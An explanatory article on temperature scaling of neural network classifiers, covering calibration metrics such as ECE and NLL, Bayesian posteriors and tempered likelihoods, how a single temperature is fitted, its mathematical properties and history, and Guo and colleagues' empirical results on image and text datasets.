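# Temperature scaling of neural network classifiers and tempered likelihoods in Bayesian inference

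## What do calibration, likelihood and posterior mean for a classifier?

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images or sentences into a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the probability of the class it picks is often too high. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single positive number, the temperature T, before they become probabilities. Bayesian statistics also uses a temperature, which sets how strongly the training data shape a probability distribution over the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Papers usually write this temperature as T too, but τ (tau) is less confusing. The two formulas look nearly alike, and judging how similar they are requires the concepts of calibration, likelihood and posterior.

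### From raw scores to a confidence

Take a network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and toad. For one photograph its last layer produces three real numbers, say 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for toad. These are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

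The exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is cat, which has the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability, 0.844. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves them unchanged. The odds of cat against dog, for example, are exp(3 − 1), or about 7.4 to 1.

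This arithmetic turns any three numbers into positive values that sum to one, so a result of 0.844 need not be a true frequency. We need labelled data to check whether photographs with a confidence of 0.844 show the predicted animal 84.4% of the time.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

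P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The definition applies to a set of predictions and says nothing useful about one. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so, as Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, observes, a confidence strictly between 0 and 1 always misses the outcome by some amount. Ten predictions at 0.7, seven of them right, are perfectly calibrated.

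*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by announced probability to check their calibration. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them. A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Most of the 1920 forecasts fall above it. For a classifier, the horizontal axis usually shows the confidence in the predicted class, and the vertical axis shows the accuracy.

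That version ignores the other classes. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives the example of two models that, given the same road image, assign the same top probability to "no creature" but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". A self-driving car might need to act differently on each prediction. Stricter definitions require the probability of every class, or the whole probability vector at once, to match observed frequencies. Most work on temperature scaling uses the weaker definition.

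The usual numerical summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose ten predictions fall into two bins as follows.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
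|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.18. Merging the two bins lowers it to 0.10, because the same ten predictions have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. Underconfidence at the low end now cancels part of the overconfidence at the high end. Using more bins leaves few predictions in each, so each bin's accuracy is mostly noise. Pavlovic gets an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five equal bins; ten bins give about 0.18 for the same predictions.

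The ECE that a paper reports is an estimate that depends on the choice of bins. *V-ECE* (2026) adds that the common estimators are not guaranteed to err consistently high or consistently low. Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, of which ECE remains the standard one, but small differences in ECE deserve little weight.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. Guo and colleagues compared two image networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The older five-layer LeNet had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Conversely, a model can be calibrated but uninformative. In Pavlovic's example, a model sees ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its ECE is exactly 0, even though its answer doesn't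 depend on the picture. The equivalent in meteorology is the climatological forecast, which is the long-run average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe this forecast as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness.

### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) responds to both faults. For one input, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class. If the photograph above shows a cat, the NLL is −ln 0.844 = 0.17. If it shows a toad, the NLL is 3.17. The NLL grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

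The name comes from statistics, where the likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. For independent labels that is a product, one factor per example, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

NLL = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Deep learning researchers call this quantity the cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy between a target distribution t and a prediction p is −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ. When the target puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the others, this reduces to −log p(true class). Training a classifier on cross-entropy is therefore maximum likelihood estimation. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats maximum likelihood as one case of a wider method, which is to choose the model with the best average score, using a score whose expected value is best when the prediction is the true distribution.

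Why should this score favour true probabilities over bold ones? Suppose that for a certain kind of blurry photograph the chance of a cat is 0.7 and the chance of a dog is 0.3. A network that outputs p for cat has expected NLL

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The derivative of the expected NLL is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the general two-class case the same way. The expected NLL is 0.611 at p = 0.7, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.765 at p = 0.9. With more classes, the expected NLL is the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. The prediction doesn't affect the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A score whose expected value is best only at the true distribution is called strictly proper.

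Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. For the blurry photographs, every p above 0.5 gives the same expected accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot reveal overconfidence. A score equal to the probability placed on the outcome is not proper at all. Its expected value here is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when the classifier claims certainty.

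Unlike ECE, NLL penalises the model that always answers "cat" for failing to tell the animals apart. If it outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three animals, its average NLL is 0.80, against nearly 0 for a model that identifies each animal with high confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues split this kind of loss into calibration loss and refinement loss, using an example with ten instances from three classes. Their model outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) for four instances, of which three belong to class 1 and one to class 2. It outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the other six, of which one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The average NLL is 1.12. Replacing each output with the actual class frequencies in its group lowers it to 0.83, and the 0.29 reduction is the calibration loss. The remaining 0.83 is refinement loss, which comes from giving the same output to instances of different classes.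 Replacing outputs in this way does not reduce it.

A proper score has a limitation as a training loss because propriety concerns the expected score over the whole population, while a network trains on a finite sample. Guo and colleagues note that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower its training NLL further just by becoming more confident.

### Prior and posterior, first for a coin

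The likelihood has so far been for one fixed model, but Bayesian inference uses it to weigh many models against each other. For example, a coin may have an unknown probability of heads, r. The prior is a distribution over r that represents what one believes before any toss, and a flat prior gives all values from 0 to 1 equal density. If ten tosses give seven heads, the likelihood of each r is the probability of the observed sequence, r⁷(1 − r)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one, which gives the posterior. With the flat prior, the posterior peaks at r = 0.7 and has a mean of 8/12, or about 0.667.

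To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages r over the posterior. The result, called the posterior predictive, gives heads a probability of 0.667, close to the 0.7 given by the best-fitting r alone. Averaging matters more when the data leave a wider range of values of r plausible. If a coin is tossed once and lands heads, the best-fitting r is 1, so tails has probability zero and the NLL is infinite if tails comes next. The posterior predictive for heads is 2/3. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two methods agree to three decimal places.

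### The same rule for network weights

In a Bayesian neural network the weights w take the place of r. With D for the training set, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the posterior as

p(w | D) = p(w) p(D | w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) is often a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the product, over the training examples, of the probabilities that a network with weights w gives to the true labels. The denominator p(D), the evidence, does not depend on w. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

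−log p(w | D) = NLL(w) − log p(w) + constant

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss summed over the training set. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is, up to a constant, a multiple of the sum of squared weights. Practitioners already add this term to the loss and call it weight decay. Ordinary training can therefore be interpreted as a search for the single most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

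It is still not Bayesian inference, as *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) insists, because it predicts with one setting. The Bayesian prediction averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Researchers can't compute this integral exactly for a modern network, so they draw M settings from an approximation to the posterior, run the input through each, and average the M sets of probabilities. Suppose three settings fit the training data about equally well and give a new photograph cat probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The average is 0.68. Training a single network might have produced any of the three, including the one that gives 0.95. If all three settings give another photograph a probability of 0.95, the average is also 0.95.

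The disagreement among settings is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the data themselves, and more data do not remove it. For example, a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to label reliably. In the ten-instance example from Silva Filho and colleagues, even a model that gave every instance its true class probabilities would have an average NLL of 0.64.

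Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as Bayesian inference with the whole posterior placed on a single setting of the weights. This does little harm when the posterior is sharply peaked and predictions barely vary within the peak. They argue that neural networks don't meet these conditions, because the data are compatible with many different settings that perform well. On their account, deep ensembles, which average several networks trained separately from different starting points, also approximate the Bayesian average, often better than methods that explore the area around a single solution. They also call neglect of epistemic uncertainty the fundamental reason for overconfidence, which is a stronger claim than the argument for averaging needs. Guo and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism,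 in which the training loss itself keeps pushing confidence up.

A temperature can be applied to a trained network's outputs or to the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Temperature scaling divides the network's logits by a temperature T, fitted on held-out labelled data, which changes the predicted probabilities but not the weights. Tempering the likelihood means raising it to the power 1/τ, which changes how much the training data count relative to the prior in the posterior over weights.

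## How does temperature scaling work?

Temperature scaling uses the same T for all classes and all inputs, so the probability of class k becomes

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose the animal classifier gives a photograph the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for toad. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 the logits are halved to 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table below adds two more temperatures and the entropy of each prediction, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 3 (about 1.10) when three classes share it equally.

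| T | Cat | Dog | Toad | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 1.09 |

The odds of cat against dog are exp(2/T), which is 7.4 at T = 1 and 2.7 at T = 2. The second value is the square root of the first because temperature scaling raises the odds between any two classes to the power 1/T. Scaling therefore doesn't require the logits, which helps when a system returns only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives the same result.

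As T falls towards 0, the probability of the class with the largest logit approaches 1. As T rises, every zₖ/T approaches 0, so the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. Dividing the logits by a positive T doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy are the same at every T.

Temperature scaling can, however, change how different inputs rank by confidence. If one photograph has logits (10, 8, 0) and another has (3, 0, 0), the second has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.91 against 0.88), but the first does at T = 3 (0.65 against 0.58). The order reverses because the second photograph has two equally likely alternatives, and both gain probability as T rises. With only two classes, the ranking doesn't change, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators,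 the fitted temperatures ran from 2.7 to 9.0 and changed neither the ranking of items nor the rates of false alarms and misses.

The name comes from statistical physics, where a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). A logit corresponds to a negative energy.

### Fitting T

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network as usual, with T = 1, and freeze its weights.
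2. Run it on labelled examples held out from training, and store the logits and the true labels.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average NLL on those examples.
4. Divide the logits by that T in every later prediction.

The held-out examples form the calibration set. Guo and colleagues allow it to be the same validation set that developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they assume it comes from the same distribution as the inputs the network will later receive. The training set is unsuitable because a large network can keep lowering its NLL there just by becoming more confident.

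The third step needs only the stored logits, so the network doesn't have to run again. Guo and colleagues found the best T in ten iterations of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and starts the search at T = 1.5.

One case needs no search at all. Imagine a two-class classifier that is 95% confident on every input but right on only 80% of the calibration set. A confidence of 0.95 means a gap between the two logits of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Scaling shrinks the gap to 2.94/T and changes the confidence to some value q, so the average NLL is

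−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The NLL is lowest at q = 0.8 for the same reason that 0.7 was the best answer for the blurry photographs. A confidence of 0.8 needs a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so T = 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1. The NLL falls from 0.64 to 0.50 while the accuracy stays at 80%. If the classifier had been right 99% of the time, it would have been underconfident, and the same calculation would give T = 2.94/4.60, or 0.64.

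Temperature scaling corrects an overconfident network by minimising cross-entropy, the same loss that the network became overconfident by minimising. Mattei and Loureiro give the usual explanation, that a network with a vast number of weights can overfit its training set, while a single number fitted to fresh data can hardly overfit. They think this explanation is incomplete. Theoretical studies of logistic regression with many input variables found that calibration does not get steadily worse as a model gains parameters, and *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which models with fewer parameters than training examples were also overconfident.

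### Why there is only one best temperature

The algebra is simpler with the inverse temperature β = 1/T. For an input whose true class is y, the NLL is

ℓ(β) = ln Σₖ exp(βzₖ) − βz_y

and its derivative is

ℓ′(β) = Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y

The sum is the average of the logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities. For the logits (4, 2, 0) at β = 1, it is 3.70. If the photograph shows a cat, the derivative is 3.70 − 4 = −0.30, so a larger β, meaning more confidence, would lower the loss. If it shows a dog, the derivative is 3.70 − 2 = 1.70, and a smaller β would lower the loss. The fitted β is the value at which these derivatives average to zero over the calibration set.

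Differentiating again gives

ℓ″(β) = Σₖ pₖzₖ² − (Σₖ pₖzₖ)²

which is the variance of the logit of a class drawn at random from the scaled probabilities. In the example it is 0.63. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in β, and the average over many examples is convex too. It is strictly convex unless all the logits are tied on every input. A strictly convex curve has at most one minimum, so any sensible search will find it. The curve plotted against T is not convex, because it levels off at ln K as T grows, but it has the same single minimum.

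The minimum also has an interpretation. The entropy H of a scaled prediction equals ln Σₖ exp(βzₖ) − β Σₖ pₖzₖ. Subtracting this from the NLL leaves

ℓ(β) − H(β) = β ℓ′(β)

At the fitted temperature the average of ℓ′ is zero, so the average NLL equals the average entropy. The average entropy is the average NLL we would expect if labels occurred with the model's predicted probabilities, so fitting T makes the observed average NLL match the expected one. For the classifier with 95% confidence, the expected value is 0.20 at T = 1 and the observed value is 0.64. At T = 2.1 both are 0.50.

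Guo and colleagues found that as they trained a network on CIFAR-100, the entropy of its raw predictions fell and the fitted temperature rose. After scaling, entropy and NLL on the validation set were equal, which follows from the algebra.

They also derive the softmax with temperature from a principle of maximum entropy. They consider every assignment of class probabilities to the calibration inputs for which the average expected logit equals the average logit of the true class, and choose the one with the highest total entropy. Solving with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint gives ln qₖ = λzₖ plus a constant for each input, which is the softmax at T = 1/λ. The calibration labels affect T only through the mean logit of the true class, so two calibration sets with the same inputs and the same mean yield the same T, even if the classifier errs on different inputs.

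### When the calibration set has no errors

If a network classifies every calibration example correctly, the true class always has the largest logit, so ℓ′ is negative at every β and the loss keeps falling as T goes to 0. In the limit, the network would assign 100% probability to its predicted class for every input, and its first mistake on new data would have an infinite NLL. Mattei and Loureiro allow that this limit could be right if the inputs fully determine the labels and the network has learned the rule perfectly, but they think a more realistic explanation is that the calibration set is too small.

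A network with a true accuracy of 95% classifies all of 50 held-out examples correctly about 8% of the time. A single error is enough to keep T above 0, because the loss on that example grows roughly in proportion to β = 1/T. With only a few errors, the estimate of T is still unreliable. If a two-class classifier that always reports 95% confidence makes one error in 50, the fitted T is 0.76, which sharpens the predictions. If it makes three, T is 1.07, which softens them.

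(T can run off to infinity as well. This happens if, on average over the calibration set, the true class has a lower logit than the mean across classes. A classifier that bad has no useful confidence to rescale.)

The simplest remedy is to require T ≥ 1, so that scaling can never make the network more confident. However, scaling then can't correct underconfidence. Another remedy is to smooth the labels. In *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng describe the targets that John Platt used for a related two-class method. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1 for a positive example, and 1/(N₋ + 2) instead of 0 for a negative one. With these targets, a predicted probability of 0 or 1 has infinite loss even when the classifier is right. Lin and colleagues prove that Platt's two-parameter fit then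 always has a finite optimum.

Suppose temperature scaling uses these smoothed targets, and the calibration set has 25 positive and 25 negative examples, all classified correctly with 95% confidence. The targets are 26/27 and 1/27, so the best logit gap is ln 26 = 3.26. The original gap is ln 19 = 2.94, so T is 2.94/3.26 = 0.90. With targets of 1 and 0, T would shrink to 0. The smoothing matters less as the set grows, because the targets approach 1 and 0.

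### Matching mean confidence to accuracy

Clarté and colleagues also divide the logits by T, but their method, expectation consistency, sets T so that the mean confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy there. Mean confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises from 0, so exactly one temperature fits any accuracy between those values. Bisection finds this temperature by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

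The motivation for expectation consistency is a property of Bayesian prediction. If a statistician knows the true prior and likelihood and averages over the posterior, the mean confidence of their predictions equals their expected accuracy. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition. Expectation consistency imposes the same equality on a network whose predictions don't come from such an average. The network can satisfy this equality and still be far from the Bayesian prediction in other ways, so the motivation is weaker than a derivation.

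The choice of rule barely mattered on photographs. Clarté and colleagues fitted the temperature with both rules for eight combinations of network and dataset. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, minimising NLL gave 1.37 and expectation consistency gave 1.38. The largest gap was for VGG19, an older type of image network, on CIFAR-100, where the values were 2.14 and 2.28.

The two rules can differ because they weight examples differently. With two classes, the derivative of the NLL for one example is the logit gap times the difference between the scaled confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. Examples with a large gap therefore count for more, whereas expectation consistency counts every example equally. Suppose half the inputs have 99% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. No single T can calibrate both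 halves. The results are:

| Rule | T | Confidence, first half (80% right) | Confidence, second half (60% right) | Mean confidence (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise NLL | 3.2 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Match confidence to accuracy | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Expectation consistency matches overall mean confidence to accuracy here, but only because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. With one bin for each half, its ECE is 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the NLL fit.

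Clarté and colleagues found the opposite in their own synthetic tests. They trained logistic regression on artificial data and varied the function that generated the labels. When that function had the same form as the model, the two rules performed almost identically. When it was a step function, the fitted temperatures differed by around 30% at 20 training examples per input dimension. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in every setting they tried. They argue that minimising cross-entropy amounts to assuming that a softmax generated the labels, so the fit is worse when that assumption is false. This explanation is plausible for these data, but the example with two halves shows that the advantage isn't general. On real photographs, the two rules gave nearly the same Brier score, a proper score based on squared errors.

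### What scaling does to a prediction

Mattei and Loureiro prove that entropy rises with temperature, as in the table for the cat photograph. This follows from the variance formula, because the derivative of entropy with respect to β is −β times the variance of the logits, and so is never positive. A stronger result, which they trace to Marshall and Olkin in 1965, is that for any m, the combined probability of the m most likely classes never rises when T rises. This result also covers other measures of uncertainty.

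These guarantees hold for each input separately, but not necessarily for averages over inputs. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph a cat probability of 0.999 and another 0.2, for an average of 0.60. At T = 2 the two probabilities become 0.97 and 0.33, and the average rises to 0.65. Both predictions are less certain, but the predicted share of cats is further from one half. This matters to anyone who uses a classifier to estimate how common each class is.

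The second property is that temperature scaling changes a prediction as little as possible for a given resulting entropy. Among all distributions q with that entropy, the closest to the original prediction p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, is p at some temperature, provided that p has a single most likely class and gives no class zero probability. This is because the divergence equals −H(q) − Σ qₖ ln pₖ. With H(q) fixed, only the second term can vary, and minimising it under the constraint gives qₖ proportional to a power of pₖ. For example, Mattei and Loureiro take the prediction (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and ask for an entropy of 0.9. The closest distribution is about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), which is the original at β = 0.37, or T = 2.7.

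By that measure of distance, temperature scaling is therefore the way to reach a given entropy that changes the prediction least. That entropy may still be wrong, because a single T fitted to the whole calibration set determines the entropy of every prediction, and some inputs may need more softening than others.

The third property sets temperature scaling apart from other linear scalers. A linear scaler multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix W and adds a vector b before the softmax. Matrix scaling, the general case, fits both W and b from the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear scaler that keeps the predicted class for every possible vector of logits.

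The proof uses ties. If all logits are 0, all classes are tied and the scaler must keep them tied, so all entries of b are equal. If two or three logits are 1 and the rest are 0, the classes with a 1 must stay tied after multiplication by W. Comparing such cases shows that all off-diagonal entries within each column of W are equal. If every logit is 1, all classes must again stay tied, so each diagonal entry exceeds the others in its column by the same amount, β. If only the first logit is 1, the first class must have the highest output, so β is positive. The scaler therefore multiplies every logit by β and adds a number that is the same for all classes, which the softmax cancels.

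A more flexible method that is guaranteed to preserve predictions must therefore be nonlinear. But the theorem requires predictions to stay the same for every possible vector of logits, including ones that never occur, so a fitted matrix might still leave every prediction on a real test set unchanged, or correct some of them. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, where changing predictions can do the most harm. They also cite Berta and colleagues' result that the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple problems, and they consider it an open question why a single temperature works as well as it does.

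### Where the method came from

According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox first used temperature scaling in a 1958 paper. Cox wanted to test whether stated probabilities of a yes-or-no event matched the outcomes. His test multiplies the log-odds of each stated probability by a number β, fits β to the outcomes, and checks whether it differs from 1. A value between 0 and 1 means, in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much", which machine learning researchers now call overconfidence. A value above 1 means that they don't vary enough.

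Medical statisticians still use a version with an added intercept, so that the corrected log-odds are α₀ plus α₁ times the original log-odds. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* calls it the most prominent way to recalibrate a risk score. The slope α₁ is also used to measure calibration, but it is a poor measure by itself. If a risk model doubles every patient's true odds of disease, the slope is 1 even though every stated risk is too high. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, reviewed 33 papers that validated medical prediction models and found that 17 of them relied on the slope alone. Similarly, a fitted T of 1 does not by itself show that a classifier is well calibrated.

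Platt (1999) had a different problem. A support vector machine, a type of classifier popular at the time, outputs a score whose sign gives the class, and that score is not a probability. Platt trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid curve to its scores f:

P(y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

For a network with two classes, let f be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0. Setting A = −1/T and B = 0 gives temperature scaling, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that a sigmoid is the right curve if the scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same variance, because Bayes' rule then makes the log-odds a linear function of the score. B is zero if the two classes are also equally common and their mean scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides.

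Silva Filho and colleagues also warn against fitting the sigmoid to probabilities instead of logits. In their tests, this barely helped an overconfident classifier and made a small neural network's calibration worse in places, because applying a sigmoid to a probability pushes values away from the middle. Temperature scaling avoids this by dividing the logits, or log-probabilities, by a number. When that number is above 1, every prediction moves towards the middle.

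Lin and colleagues found that Platt's published pseudocode for his two-parameter fit computed the loss incorrectly, using the last example's target for all the examples. After they fixed this, the code still produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit on one of their two datasets. Their version rewrites the formula so that the program never takes the logarithm of zero.

The softmax with a temperature became widely known in deep learning through distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that a large network's tiny probabilities carry information. An image of a handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, which shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. At T = 1, such small probabilities hardly affect the loss. At T = 20, they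 become about 0.50 and 0.35 times the probability of a 2, large enough for the small network to learn from. The small network trains at the same high temperature and uses T = 1 after training.

On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network's errors fell to 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's outputs at T = 20. They chose this training temperature by how well the smaller network performed, and no step of the procedure involves comparing confidence with accuracy.

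Guo and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in 2017. They presented temperature scaling as the simplest extension of Platt's method to many classes and credited the formula to distillation and statistical mechanics. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use for calibrating probabilistic models, though Cox's test is one for events with two outcomes. Their new contributions were a single temperature for any number of classes and evidence that it works on deep networks. Silva Filho and colleagues count temperature scaling among the default methods in deep learning, and scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, offers it.

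## How badly calibrated are neural networks, and how much does one temperature fix?

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 pairings of a network with a dataset. Fifteen used photographs: 200 species of birds, 196 types of car, house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and everyday scenes in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The other four used text, either news articles (20 News and Reuters) or film reviews with coarse or fine sentiment labels.

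They split each dataset into three parts. On CIFAR-100, for example, they trained on 45,000 images, fitted T on 5,000 others and measured the results on another 10,000. They computed ECE with 15 bins of equal width, and it was typically between 4% and 10% before scaling. The table gives seven of the 19 results. The number after a network's name is its number of layers, and DAN is a small text network that averages word representations.

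| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 5.9% | 3.28% | 0.33% | 0.223 | 0.175 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 9.19% | 1.85% | 0.979 | 0.879 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.896 | 0.866 |
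| 20 News | DAN-3 | 20.1% | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.795 | 0.739 |
| Reuters | DAN-3 | 3.0% | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE in 18 of the 19 cases, and in 16 of them by more than half. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet made many fewer errors than the older LeNet. It was far worse calibrated than the LeNet before scaling and better calibrated afterward.

Reuters is the exception, with ECE rising from 0.85% to 0.91%, but this is weak evidence. The test set has 2,189 articles, so one article changes accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, which is about the size of the rise in ECE. The NLL on the same articles fell slightly. Guo and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct, and that the split of the data or the choice of bins may have affected the measurement.

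### Why the 2017 networks were overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. To find out what had changed since then, Guo and colleagues varied four features of a network.

- **Depth.** They trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-100, with 64 filters in each layer. Extra depth can reduce the number of errors, but ECE grew substantially.
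- **Width.** They fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters. ECE grew with width too.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the values inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, whatever learning rate they used.
- **Weight decay.** Stronger weight decay lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet, and continued to do so well past the setting with the best accuracy. Developers had been moving the other way. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

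Even the smallest networks in the depth and width tests were somewhat miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues report that miscalibration goes together with high capacity and weak regularisation, but write that they "cannot claim causality".

Their proposed mechanism operates late in training. For example, a two-class network that has learned every training label, with a gap of 3 between its logits on every image, has a training NLL of 0.049. If training doubles all the logits, the gap becomes 6 and the training NLL falls to 0.002, so the network can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. If 90% of its predictions on new images are right, the doubling leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the test NLL from 0.35 to 0.60, because each error adds about twice as much to the loss.

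Guo and colleagues observed something similar in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. Over the following epochs, the network's probabilities overfit the training data and test NLL rose again, even though test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) add some evidence about regularisation in *LiST*. They trained networks under different caps on how fast the logits can change as the input changes. Networks were underconfident with a low cap and overconfident with a high one, and calibration was best in between. Because the experimenters set the cap themselves, this is closer to a causal test than a comparison of existing architectures would be, but it covers only one kind of constraint.

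Theoretical studies of logistic regression suggest that the role of model size in overconfidence is less clear than it seemed in 2017. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites one such analysis, by Bai and colleagues, which shows that having too many parameters is not the only cause of overconfidence.

### Train for discrimination, then calibrate

A network can become a better classifier while its probabilities get worse, which makes it unclear when to stop training. Early stopping usually keeps the epoch with the lowest NLL on validation data. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong epoch if one plans to apply temperature scaling afterwards.

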